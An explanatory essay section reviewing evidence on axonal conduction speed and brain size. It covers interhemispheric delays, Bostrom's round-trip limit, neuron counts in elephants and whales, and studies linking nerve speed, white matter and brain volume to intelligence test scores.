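Methods may not always agree like this, because each is sensitive to different axons. Skoven, Andersson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* by examining one pathway in rats with several methods, using some animals for more than one method. They first made neurons in one hemisphere sensitive to light, activated them with a laser, and timed the response at the matching point in the other hemisphere. The signal took an average of 5.6 milliseconds to travel 11.5 millimetres, a speed of about 2 metres per second. According to the standard formula, axons that carry signals at this speed are only 0.26 micrometres thick.

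Under an electron microscope, the most common axon thickness in the pathway was 0.31 micrometres, close to the value implied by the timing. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gave 1.3 to 2.2 micrometres, which would mean that the rats' signals crossed in 1 millisecond or less, at least five times as fast as the electrodes showed. The scanner could not reliably measure axons thinner than about 2 micrometres, and thick axons dominate its signal even when they are rare.

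Electron microscopy also introduces a bias, because drying the tissue shrinks it. Skoven and colleagues compared dried samples with samples frozen to preserve their natural size. The most common axons had shrunk by 21% and the thick ones by 53%, so they corrected for the average, 37%. They warn that this correction may be less accurate for primates, which have more thick axons. If it applies to the human samples of Ruthig and colleagues, the median fibre of the corpus callosum is 1.9 micrometres thick in life instead of 1.19. Its signals would then travel at 5.4 metres per second instead of 3.4, and cross in 22 milliseconds instead of 34.

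Ruthig and colleagues mention other uncertainties. Their five donors were aged 60 to 78, and the tissue had begun to decay before it was preserved. The researchers also measured each axon's thickness as the shortest width of its outline, which gives lower values than the diameter of a circle of equal area would. None of these problems seems large enough to mean that the typical human axon is fast. Estimates from anatomy and from stimulation put the typical crossing time at 20 to 35 milliseconds.

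Another comparison by Skoven and colleagues pairs the faster axons of humans with the ordinary axons of rats. When researchers stimulate one side of the human brain with a magnetic pulse through the skull, the effect reaches the other side in 5 to 13 milliseconds. This is not much longer than the 5.6 milliseconds in rats, although the distance is ten times as great. But the pulse mainly activates large neurons, whose axons would be 1.1 to 3.1 micrometres thick by the standard formula, while the rat recordings mostly reflect thin axons. The comparison therefore confirms that large brains have some fast connections, but it does not show that a typical human axon makes up for the extra distance.

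Comparing axons within a single human brain is a fairer test of that. Ruthig and colleagues found that fibres in the corpus callosum are about 25% thicker and 26% faster than the short fibres just below the cortex. The callosal fibres are roughly three times as long, so the extra speed of a typical one makes up for only a small part of its extra length.

MRI could in principle map signal speeds in healthy people without surgery. In *Non-invasive prediction of conduction velocities in the human brain*, Asadi, Spencer and Gomez (2025) combined several MRI measures of white matter to predict the speeds measured in patients by stimulation. Their model explained 29% of the variation, so scans cannot yet replace electrodes.

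### Whether fast work stays in one hemisphere

These measurements support the crossing time that Ringo and colleagues assumed, so their argument depends on whether the brain has responded to the delay by dividing its work.

Language is the best-known function that usually depends mostly on one hemisphere, and its delays fit the argument. Lemaréchal and colleagues measured signal delays between the regions that contain the two classic language areas, Broca's area in the frontal lobe and Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe. Signals took 5.1 milliseconds in one direction and 6.2 in the other, so a round trip took about 11 milliseconds. If the two areas were in opposite hemispheres and each crossing took 26 milliseconds, a round trip would take 52. Five round trips would then take about a quarter of a second, roughly the length of a syllable.

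Cortical areas in opposite hemispheres also have fewer axons between them than areas in the same hemisphere. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* puts the median at about 1,300 axons between two areas in opposite hemispheres, compared with about 6,200 between two in the same hemisphere. If few of those 1,300 are thick, the two areas have very little capacity for fast signals, which supports the claim that detailed work would exceed it.

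Behavioural experiments have produced mixed results. People often judge the fine timing of sounds and flashes better with the left hemisphere, as one would expect if the brain keeps time-critical work on one side. But when people are free to use one hemisphere or both, they seem to use one for simple tasks and both for complex ones, so the delay evidently does not stop the hemispheres from cooperating on hard problems. Ringo and colleagues could reply that a complex task need not be urgent, and that a single exchange of results between the hemispheres takes little time.

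Distance may also matter more than the boundary between the hemispheres. Lemaréchal and colleagues found that signals took 17 milliseconds to travel between a frontal and a parietal region on the same side, about two thirds as long as in their example between hemispheres. If delay shapes the brain's layout, areas that work together should also be close together within each hemisphere. Delay alone cannot explain why language is on the left in most people, since placing it on the right would be just as compact.

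A rival theory holds that slow axons are useful. A neuron fires most readily when its inputs arrive together. If one signal takes 50 milliseconds longer to reach it than another, the neuron responds best when the slower signal starts 50 milliseconds earlier. Neurons with many different delays could recognise longer patterns in time, such as the difference between the sounds "b" and "p". Robert Miller, one of Liewald's co-authors, proposed that the left hemisphere is better at such tasks because its axons are slower on average. Liewald and colleagues compared the two sides of three human brains. One had significantly thicker axons on the right in one of two bundles, as Miller's theory predicts, but the other two showed no significant difference. Their method could not count axons without myelin, so it may have missed a difference.

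The conjecture therefore remains a plausible partial explanation, though it has not been decisively tested. Typical axons barely thicken as brains grow, so signals should take longer to cross larger brains. If a brain had five times the volume of a human one and axons of the same average speed, a crossing that takes 25 milliseconds in humans would take about 43. Specialisation would let such a brain keep its urgent computations fast by confining each to a compact region, but fewer neurons could then take part in each one. This limit on how much of a very large brain can work on a problem applies only when the work must be fast.

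### Brain rhythms in small and large mammals

Large groups of neurons often fire in waves, which electrodes record as regular rises and falls in voltage. The slowest rhythms take more than a second per cycle, while the fastest repeat over a hundred times a second. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, reviewed these rhythms across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. They found that the hierarchy of rhythms is very similar across these species, which lets networks communicate at about the same speed in a large brain as in a small one.

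Hari and Parkkonen cite another figure, that mammalian brains differ by a factor of 17,000 in volume. That makes the largest about 26 times as wide as the smallest. If a brain rhythm depended on signals crossing the whole brain at a fixed speed, one with 40 cycles per second in the smallest mammal would slow to about 1.5 in the largest. Most brain rhythms do not slow down in larger animals, though heartbeat and breathing do.

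Buzsáki and colleagues point to thick long-range axons as one way large brains keep their timing. How much these axons help depends on the length of a rhythm's cycle. At 40 cycles per second, a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a signal that takes 25 milliseconds to cross the human brain arrives a full cycle late, while one that takes 5 milliseconds arrives a fifth of a cycle late. At 10 cycles per second, the slower signal is only a quarter of a cycle late. Distant regions could thus share slow rhythms through ordinary axons, but they would probably need thick ones to keep fast rhythms in step.

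The constant frequencies alone are not strong evidence of such compensation, because a small local circuit could set the pace without any long-distance signals. Hari and Parkkonen also mention this possibility. Neurons have similar electrical properties in all mammals, and synapses need similar timing to strengthen when one neuron helps make another fire. Mammals' muscles also contract by the same mechanism, which places similar demands on the brain. Any of these could hold the frequency steady while signals across the brain became slower.

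Rhythms shared by distant regions provide better evidence. Liewald and colleagues cite experiments on mice and cats in which cutting the corpus callosum abolished synchrony between the hemispheres, so this synchrony requires long axons, at least in those animals. The researchers also note that the brain responds to a sight or sound only modestly later in humans than in rodents, considering the difference in size. This suggests that large brains compensate for distance on the pathways where speed matters most.

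Rhythms in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, do tend to be slower and less continuous in larger mammals. In rodents, a hippocampal rhythm called theta, at 5 to 12 cycles per second, helps to organise learning. Causse, Curot and colleagues (2026), in *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*, recorded from the hippocampus of 27 people as they learned which members of a community knew each other. Bursts of about 2 cycles per second grew stronger when people learned or recalled these links. People later remembered best the photographs that had evoked the strongest bursts during learning. A faster rhythm of about 6 cycles per second was also present but did not change with learning in this way.

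If the human bursts do the same job as theta in rodents, the rhythm has become two to five times slower. Human brains have about 750 times the volume of rodent brains, according to Skoven and colleagues, which makes them about nine times as wide. The rhythm has therefore slowed by less than the distances have grown. Longer delays may be the cause, but Causse and colleagues did not test that explanation against others. People still have excellent memories, so the process did not become worse as it slowed.

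### Bostrom's requirement at measured speeds

The measurements in living people put the speed of typical axons at 3.9 metres per second instead of 3.4, which barely changes the size of brain that could meet Bostrom's requirement of a 10-millisecond round trip. The largest possible sphere grows from 1.7 to 1.95 centimetres across, with a volume of about 3.9 cubic centimetres. The human brain is still far too large to meet the requirement.

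A few human axons meet the 10-millisecond limit, because they carry a signal across in 3 to 5 milliseconds, which allows a round trip in 6 to 10. But Bostrom's version, in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, requires a fast round trip between any two elements of the brain, so a few fast axons are not enough. If the requirement applied only to a small set of fast connections, axons that conduct at 50 metres per second would allow a sphere 25 centimetres across, with a volume of about 8 litres, or six human brains. Thicker axons would allow a larger one. The largest brain the limit allows could therefore be the size of a cherry or several times the size of ours, depending on which axons must meet it.

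At 3.9 metres per second, a signal on a typical axon takes about 60 milliseconds to make a round trip between the human hemispheres. Human minds work with this delay, and a mind could perhaps tolerate a far longer one. To derive a maximum brain size from signal speed, we would need to find a kind of thinking that longer round trips make impossible, not just slower.

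## Elephants and whales, the owners of the largest brains

Signals take longer to cross the brains of several animals than to cross ours. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kilograms and a fin whale's about 7.1, roughly three and five times as much as a human brain. Both animals should be cleverer than people if intelligence simply rises with brain size, and unusually dull if distance badly damages thinking. Elephants can cooperate and recognise themselves in mirrors, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees in mirror recognition and tool use, although a chimpanzee's brain weighs only a tenth as much. How this comparison bears on the effect of size depends on how many neurons the large brains contain and where those neurons are.

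### How many neurons the largest brains contain

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons in the right half of one adult elephant's brain and doubled the result. They cut the half-brain into 381 pieces, dissolved each into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, and used a stain that marks the nuclei of neurons to count them in small samples. The whole brain came to 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure of 86 billion, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but contains only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in humans.

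Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. The researchers suspect that the elephant needs the extra neurons to control its trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in almost any way. If so, the elephant's huge total number of neurons is a poor measure of its intelligence. But the cerebellum exchanges signals with parts of the cortex involved in thinking, so some of the extra neurons may do more than control the trunk.

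The neuron counts for whales are in dispute. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) studied the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They counted neurons under a microscope in small samples of the cortex and scaled the counts up to its full volume. The average was 37.2 billion, almost twice the human number by the same method. But in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half the brain of a minke whale and found only 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. An earlier study that used microscope samples had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species.

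| Animal | Brain mass (kg) | Cortical neurons from dissolved tissue (billions) | Cortical neurons from microscope samples (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 | 16.3 | 21 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 | 6–7 | – |
| African elephant | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7–8 |
| Minke whale | 2.7 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 | 3.5 (predicted) | 37.2 |
| Blue whale | 6.8 | 5.1 (predicted) | – |
| Fin whale | 7.1 | 5.2 (predicted) | – |

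The predictions come from a rule that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use to estimate the number of cortical neurons from brain mass in whales and hoofed mammals. Human counts also vary, but only about twofold, compared with tenfold for the pilot whale. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three human studies with averages between 10 and 21 billion.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high whale counts to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 per pilot whale. This explanation seems incomplete. A small random sample makes an estimate less precise but does not bias it upwards, and counting 200 neurons should give an error of only about 7%. The estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Sampling unusually dense regions would not explain the high counts either,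 because the densest block of minke cortex contained 4,510 neurons per milligram, while the pilot whale figure implies about 30,000. Either one of the methods has a systematic error or the two species differ enormously.

There are still good reasons to prefer the low counts. The minke whale fits a trend across dozens of other mammals, and the two methods roughly agree on how many supporting cells its cortex contains. The result also confirmed the prediction in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) that whales would follow the pattern it found in hoofed mammals, their closest living relatives. However, the elephant and minke counts each rest on a single animal, and overlapping teams made both. The obvious next test would be to dissolve a pilot whale's brain to count its cells.

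### Why most large brains have loosely packed neurons

In most mammals, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons. A larger neuron can connect to more others, but it takes up more room and sits farther from its neighbours. The elephant's grey matter has about 3,700 neurons per milligram, compared with 21,000 in humans and 122,000 in mice. Supporting cells are about equally dense in all mammals, so the difference comes from the neurons themselves. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that the elephant's cortical neurons, including all their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger on average than those of other mammals.

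Primates are different. Jon Kaas, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, and his colleagues found that most cortical neurons in primates grow very little as brains get larger. A few do grow, and these may carry the long-distance connections. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give the relation between the mass of the cortex and its number of neurons, N, as

mass ∝ N^1.58 in other mammals, and mass ∝ N^1.09 in primates.

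With ten times as many neurons, the cortex becomes about 38 times heavier in a typical non-primate but only 12 times heavier in a primate. Scientific American applies a similar rule for rodents to the whole brain and estimates that a rodent with 100 billion neurons, the rounded human figure, would need a 45-kilogram brain. With 86 billion neurons, it would need a brain of about 36 kilograms. The elephant has three times as many neurons as that 86-billion-neuron rodent in a brain about an eighth as heavy, because its cerebellum packs them tightly. Loose packing is therefore specific to particular lineages and brain regions, and large brains don't require it.

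A primate cortex as heavy as the elephant's would contain nearly 50 billion neurons by the same relation. If the low counts are right, no living animal has close to that many, so elephants and whales cannot show what would happen if a human-type brain grew. If the high count is right, the pilot whale comes close. It would then be important to know how intelligent pilot whales are, but Mortensen and colleagues note that the species' cognitive abilities are unknown.

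### Neuron number and signal speed as a measure of intelligence

Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who define intelligence as flexible behaviour, compared brains across species in *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* (2005). They conclude that intelligence correlates better with the number of cortical neurons and the speed of signals along axons than with brain size, whether absolute or relative to the body.

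Relative brain size predicts intelligence poorly. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans score about 7.5. The African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

Roth and Dicke's measure is hard to test because their ranking of intelligence is coarse. It places humans above great apes, great apes above monkeys, and primates, elephants and whales above other mammals. The ranking rests on judgements about the complexity of behaviour, since it is hard to design one test that is equally fair to animals with hands, trunks and flippers. Bottlenose dolphins can learn symbols and compare quantities, which some researchers take as evidence of exceptional intelligence. Paul Manger, a co-author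 of both the elephant and minke counts, disputes that these abilities set dolphins apart from other vertebrates.

There are also few independent cases. The mammals with the most cortical neurons belong to three main groups, and species within a group resemble each other partly because they share ancestors. When two brain features can be chosen to explain only a handful of ranks, other pairs might fit just as well.

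The estimates available in 2005 gave humans only marginally more cortical neurons than elephants and whales. That difference was too small to explain why humans are so much more intelligent, so signal speed had to account for much of the gap. If the newer counts are right and humans have three times as many cortical neurons as elephants and five times as many as minke whales, they rank clearly first on number alone. This strengthens the case that neuron number matters but removes one of the main reasons to think that signal speed does.

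The evidence on speed is weak. Roth told Scientific American that because neurons in elephants and whales are loosely packed, impulses travel farther and much more slowly. Longer distances delay a signal, but its speed depends on the axon's thickness and myelin, and signals in the widest axons between the hemispheres cross a whale's brain in about the same time as a shrew's. Typical axons in these large brains may be slower than ours or just as fast. Recordings from the cortex of a living elephant would help settle the question.

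Several animals don't fit the measure well. Crows and parrots solve hard problems with very small brains. Roth later attributed this to their tiny, tightly packed neurons, which allow many neurons with short distances between them, but Mortensen and colleagues argue that birds have far fewer neurons than mammals with similar abilities. The pilot whale would fit worst of all if it really had 37 billion cortical neurons. Elephants fit fairly well, since they have slightly fewer cortical neurons than chimpanzees and do somewhat worse on the tests mentioned above.

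A neuron in one species may also do less than a neuron in another. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched input fibres than a giraffe's, and fewer contact points for incoming signals. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about 35% in hoofed mammals, so they may use part of their energy to warm the brain. The researchers would place large whales between monkeys and great apes based on neuron number alone, but they warn that the same number of neurons might achieve less in a whale than in a primate.

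### Delay to the limbs and delay within the brain

Elephants do react slowly. In *Scaling of sensorimotor control in terrestrial mammals* (2010), More, Hutchinson and colleagues stimulated the leg nerves of shrews and an elephant at two points and timed the muscle's response to each. The fastest signals travelled at 42 metres per second in the shrews and 70 in the elephant. An elephant's leg is about a hundred times as long as a shrew's, so its signals take more than fifty times as long to arrive.

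Thicker nerves could not remove this delay. To keep travel time constant, the diameter of each fibre would have to grow with leg length, L, and its cross-section with L². To control each cubic centimetre of tissue as finely as before, the number of fibres would have to grow with volume, or L³. The cross-section of the whole nerve would then grow as

L² × L³ = L⁵

A shrew's main leg nerve is 0.3 millimetres thick. An elephant's would have to be 30 metres thick to match it in both speed and precision.

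Travel along nerves is only part of a reflex. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, added up every step of the fastest leg reflex, from the stretch of a muscle to the peak of the force with which it responds. For an animal of M kilograms, the total is about

31 × M^0.21 milliseconds

The estimated reflex delay is about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 180 in a 5-tonne elephant. Nerve travel takes about 70 milliseconds in the elephant, but its muscles take longer, about 25 milliseconds to begin pulling and another 95 to reach full force. The single synapse in the spinal cord takes 0.7 milliseconds, which the researchers assume is the same in all mammals.

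Larger animals also move more slowly, which offsets most of the delay. At the speed where an animal would change from a trot to a gallop, the reflex would take up about 25% of the time a shrew's foot is on the ground, and 60% for an elephant. In the models of *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, the mechanical delay in swinging a leg or recovering balance grows even faster with body mass than the reflex delay does. Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026) add in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* that larger animals have proportionally weaker muscles.

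These delays in signals to and from the limbs do not slow thinking that needs no movement. An elephant's brain is only about one and a half times as wide as a human's, so a typical signal that takes 25 milliseconds to cross our brain should take about 37 to cross an elephant's if the axons conduct at the same speed. The extra 12 milliseconds are minor compared with the 180 it takes the leg to respond. More and colleagues suggest that large animals have to rely more on prediction because the body has already moved by the time signals from the foot arrive. Long limbs may therefore give the brain more work, but they do not prevent it from solving problems that need no movement.

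### Why the blue whale has no larger brain

A blue whale weighs around 100 tonnes, and its brain makes up only about 0.007% of that. Its calf is the size of a hippopotamus at birth, so a narrow birth canal is unlikely to limit the size of its brain. Some writers conclude that a larger brain would have been almost no burden to the whale, and that evolution would have produced one if it were useful. On this view, extra neurons stop being useful at around the numbers that elephants, whales and humans have, perhaps because signals take too long or because one body can gather only a limited amount of information.

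The premise about energy is plausible. A human body uses about 100 watts at rest. If power use grows with body mass to the power 3/4, a common rule of thumb, a blue whale uses about 23,000 watts. A brain ten times as heavy as its present one would weigh 68 kilograms and use just under 1,000 watts if each kilogram used as much power as a kilogram of human brain tissue. That is about 4% of the whale's total, compared with 20% in humans.

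The idea of a shared ceiling is weaker, because neuron counts in elephants, humans and whales do not seem to stop at the same limit. Elephants have 257 billion neurons, humans 86 billion and minke whales 57 billion. In the cortex alone, humans have far more than either.

Even if a larger brain needs little energy, it will not evolve unless it helps the animal leave more offspring. Blue whales may have little use for more intelligence, because they feed by engulfing swarms of krill, which are easy to outwit. Killer whales hunt larger and cleverer prey, often in groups, and have brains nearly as heavy as a blue whale's in much smaller bodies. This fits the idea that the value of a large brain depends on how an animal lives.

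A whale also has no hands. It could not build a trap or light a fire even if it thought to, so it cannot gain some of the benefits that intelligence brought to human ancestors. Elephants are a partial counterexample, since their trunks can handle objects but they still have far fewer cortical neurons than humans. Slow reproduction may matter too, because it gives natural selection fewer generations in which to act. But it cannot be decisive, since human ancestors also bred slowly and their brains roughly tripled in size in about three million years.

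Whales may have large brains for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Water can draw heat from a body about 90 times as fast as air, and Manger has proposed that whale brains grew when the oceans cooled because larger brains could keep themselves warm. Other researchers think that complex social lives drove the growth. If Manger is right, whales have large brains more because the sea was cold than because extra neurons were useful.

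Finally, whales may be unable to evolve the kind of brain that would help. Embryos build brains in a long sequence of steps, and a mutation that changes an early step can disrupt all the later ones. A blue whale would need a brain of about 48 kilograms to have as many cortical neurons as a human, according to the rule that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues apply to whales. Packing neurons more tightly, as primates do, would work better. But natural selection can only favour changes that help at each step, and in the whale's lineage neurons have usually become larger as their number increased.

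## Nerve conduction speed and test scores among people

Elephants and whales differ from humans in so many ways that comparing species cannot isolate the effect of slow signals. People are easier to compare because their brains share one design and are roughly the same size. If slow conduction limits intelligence, people with faster nerves might score higher on intelligence tests. Researchers usually express such a link as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two measurements are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one predicts the other perfectly. The square of r gives the share of the variation in scores that nerve speed accounts for, which is 9% when r is 0.3.

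### The speed of the visual pathway

*Conduction velocity in a brain nerve pathway of normal adults* (Reed and Jensen, 1992) estimated how fast signals travel from the eye to the visual cortex in 147 male students. The estimates used the length of each student's head and the delay of the P100, a wave that electrodes at the back of the head pick up about a tenth of a second after the eyes see a flash or a changing pattern. The estimated speed correlated with scores on a nonverbal intelligence test at 0.26. Students' scores vary less than those of the general public, which tends to weaken correlations, and correcting for this raised the figure to 0.37. Speed accounted for 7% of the variation in scores, or 14% after the correction.

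Conduction is only part of the delay, because the retina also has to process the image and the signal has to cross several synapses on its way to the cortex. If two people have the same delay, the calculation also gives a higher speed to the one with the longer head. Since people with larger brains score slightly higher on average, head size may have produced some of the correlation. Johnson, Reed and Vernon (2005) defended the measure against critics in *Brain Nerve Conduction Velocity Is a Valid and Useful Construct*.

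The follow-up, *Confirmation of Correlation between Brain Nerve Conduction Velocity and Intelligence Level* (2004), gave weaker support than its title suggests. It tested 186 men and 201 women with three versions of the speed measurement and nine mental tests, giving 27 correlations for each sex. None was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In samples this large, a correlation of roughly 0.23 would have passed that test, so every correlation must have been smaller than the original 0.26.

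Still, 25 of the 27 correlations were positive in men and 20 in women, which the paper describes as very unlikely to be chance. That calculation assumes the 27 results are independent, but the same people took all nine tests, and people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A chance pattern in one sample could therefore easily make most of the correlations positive, though a weak link remains possible. Men's signals were also 4% faster than women's in all three versions. The paper attributes this to faster white matter growth in adolescence, but men's longer heads could produce much the same difference.

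Reed and Jensen had proposed that fast conduction speeds up information processing, which raises intelligence. They tested this in *Choice reaction time and visual pathway nerve conduction velocity* (1993), using the same 147 students. Conduction speed and reaction time each correlated with intelligence, but apparently not with each other. If conduction affected intelligence only by speeding up reactions, its correlation with reaction time should have been stronger than its correlation with intelligence. Fast conduction might raise intelligence in some other way, or a third factor such as general health might improve both conduction and test scores.

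### Nerves in the arm

Signals in the arm give a purer measure of conduction speed because there are no synapses between the wrist and the elbow. Edward Reed suggested that genes for the proteins that transmit signals might affect nerves throughout the body, so conduction speed in the arm could indicate speed in the brain. An early study, *Intelligence, reaction times, and peripheral nerve conduction velocity* (Vernon and Mori, 1992), found correlations of 0.42 and 0.48 between arm conduction speed and intelligence test scores in two samples of students.

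Other studies did not reproduce these results. Philip Vernon himself found no link in 1994, when he and John Wickett used the same intelligence test and procedure on 38 women. Paul Barrett and colleagues had found none in 44 British adults, and Reed and Jensen found none in 200 men. *Genetic Mediation of the Correlation Between Peripheral Nerve Conduction Velocity and IQ* (Rijsdijk and Boomsma, 1997) reviews these studies and adds the largest samples, from Dutch twins tested at 16 and again at 18.

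| Study | People | Correlation between arm nerve speed and test score |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues (1990) | 44 | 0.00 |
| Reed and Jensen (1991) | 200 men | 0.04 and −0.07 in two groups |
| Vernon and Mori, first sample | 85 | 0.42 |
| Vernon and Mori, second sample | 88 | 0.48 |
| Wickett and Vernon (1994) | 38 women | 0.02 and −0.12 for two stretches of nerve |
| Dutch twins at 16 | 312 | −0.02 |
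| Dutch twins at 18 | 346 | 0.15 |

The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is about 0.11, or 0.04 without Vernon and Mori's samples. Some of the failures to find a correlation have possible explanations. Studies of 38 or 44 people could easily miss a correlation of 0.3. Cold nerves also conduct more slowly, and Reed and Jensen adjusted for arm temperature statistically instead of controlling it. Neither explanation applies to the twins at 16.

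At 18, the correlation of 0.15 was statistically significant but accounted for only 2% of the variation in scores. Two measurements of a twin's nerve speed in the same session agreed almost perfectly, at 0.97, but speeds at 16 and 18 correlated at only 0.13. Rijsdijk and Boomsma suggest that the twins' nerves were still maturing at different rates, and that the link with intelligence appears only once nerves have finished maturing. The correlation with test scores was higher among twins whose nerves had stopped getting faster, at 0.21 compared with 0.08 for the rest, but this difference was not significant. A speed that changes so much in two years is unlikely to set a lasting limit on intelligence.

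Results even differ between nerves in the same arm. In *Correlations Between Nonverbal Intelligence and Nerve Conduction Velocities* (2009), men with faster signals in one nerve of the right arm scored higher on nonverbal intelligence. Among men without left-handed relatives, those with faster signals in a neighbouring nerve scored lower.

Nerve speed in the arm may be a poor guide to nerve speed in the brain, where a different type of cell makes the myelin. Reed and Jensen found no correlation between a person's speed in the arm and in the visual pathway. In 1993 they also stimulated a nerve at students' wrists and timed the signal at several points on its way to the brain. Test scores were unrelated to the time from wrist to spinal cord, but they correlated at −0.22 with the time from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the cortex, so students with shorter delays scored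 slightly higher. The best evidence linking nerve speed to test scores thus comes from the brain, but the correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 found there have not replicated well in larger samples.

### Short paths in brain networks

Scientific American cites two 2009 studies as evidence that people whose brain areas communicate fastest are also the brightest, but neither study measured conduction speed.

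Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues scanned 19 people at rest for eight minutes. They treated two points in the brain as linked if their activity rose and fell together, then counted how many links a signal would need to cross to get from any point to any other. People with shorter paths had higher IQs, with a correlation of about −0.55. With a sample of 19, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8. Path length measures the number of links but not how long signals take to cross them, so a brain with slow axons and direct routes could still have a short path length.

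Bassett, Bullmore and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive fitness of cost-efficient brain functional networks*, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 29 healthy men during a memory task. They calculated each man's "cost efficiency" by measuring how easily signals could spread through his brain network and subtracting the share of possible connections it used. Men with higher cost efficiency remembered more accurately. The correlation was 0.33 for rhythms of 12 to 20 cycles per second, which was not quite significant, and 0.40 for rhythms of 20 to 30. Bassett and colleagues suggest that these rhythms are slow enough to coordinate distant areas despite the delay along axons.

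Work on anatomical wiring also looked promising at first. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* divided 79 young adults into two groups by IQ and found more efficient networks in the higher-scoring group.

Larger samples have not confirmed the results for networks at rest. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, applied the same analysis to four data sets totaling more than 2,000 people. Correlations between intelligence and the efficiency of the whole network ranged from −0.05 to 0.10, and none was significant. An earlier study of 1,096 people had also found no association. No individual brain area's efficiency predicted intelligence in all four data sets, and the predictive areas mostly differed even between repeated scans of the same people. Van den Heuvel's result was probably a chance finding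 or a large overestimate.

### Matching fast and slow regions

More recently, researchers have studied whether a brain benefits when each region works at the right speed. Areas that process sights and sounds respond quickly to new input, while areas involved in planning combine information over longer periods. Jason Kim of Cornell, Linden Parkes of Rutgers and their colleagues modelled these differences using scans of 960 people. According to Petrova (2026), *Fascinating new neuroscience model predicts intelligence by mapping the brain's internal clocks*, their program adjusted how quickly activity fades in each region until the model could reproduce the brain's changes from one pattern of activity to another. The model needed less input to make these changes when each region had its own timescale.

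People whose wiring better matched their regions' timescales switched between patterns more often and tended to do better on mental tests, including tests of reasoning and spatial orientation. The paper's abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, doesn't give the size of the link with cognition. The scans track changes over seconds, so they could not detect differences of a few milliseconds in conduction. The study is more relevant to the layout of a large brain than to its maximum size. If some regions work best when they are slow, a designer could place those regions far apart with little loss of performance and keep the fast ones together.

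### White matter and processing speed

Other studies examine the condition of the white matter that carries long-distance signals. A common measure is how much more readily water diffuses along the fibres than across them, which tends to fall when the fibres or their myelin deteriorate. *Brain white matter tract integrity as a neural foundation for general intelligence* combined this with two other measures in 420 people in their early seventies. Together the three accounted for 10% of the variation in intelligence, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. Once the researchers took processing speed into account, white matter no longer predicted intelligence. *White matter, cognition and psychotic-like experiences in UK Biobank* found a similar pattern in a larger sample, but processing speed explained only part of the link between white matter and intelligence.

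This is the best support so far for the idea that fast signals make people more intelligent, and it has held up better than the research on networks. However, it comes largely from older people, whose white matter has had decades to deteriorate. *Brain white matter structure and information processing speed in healthy older age* includes intelligence scores from when its participants were 11, and these were mostly unrelated to the state of their white matter about sixty years later. The link in old age may therefore reflect damage more than a lifelong advantage of having fast axons.

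These scans also don't measure speed directly, and Asadi and colleagues could predict it from them only roughly. Time limits make test scores harder to interpret too, because a person who thinks slowly but well will lose points on a timed test. *Intelligence and thinking speed* (Dolan, 2023) reports a study in which people with higher fluid intelligence, a measure of problem-solving ability, took longer over difficult tasks than people with lower scores.

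### Brain volume as a comparison

Brain volume predicts test scores about as well as the early studies suggested conduction speed does, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used scans and test results from more than 18,000 people aged 44 to 81. After they adjusted for age and sex, brain volume had a correlation of about 0.28 with general intelligence, so it accounts for just under 8% of the variation.

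Signals also travel farther in a larger human brain, since a brain with 10% more volume is about 3% wider. Yet people with larger brains score slightly higher on average. Within the human range, the disadvantage of the extra distance must therefore be smaller than whatever advantage comes with size.

Extending this result to a brain ten times larger would be a mistake. People's brain volumes typically differ from the average by about 10%, so a correlation of 0.28 means that 10% more volume goes with about 4 more IQ points. If every further increase of the same absolute size added 4 points, a tenfold enlargement would add more than 350. If every further increase of 10% over the previous volume added 4 points, it would add about 100. If the benefit levelled off just beyond the largest human brains, it would add almost nothing. These three relationships are nearly identical over the narrow range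 of human brain volumes, so researchers could hardly distinguish them even with a million more scans.

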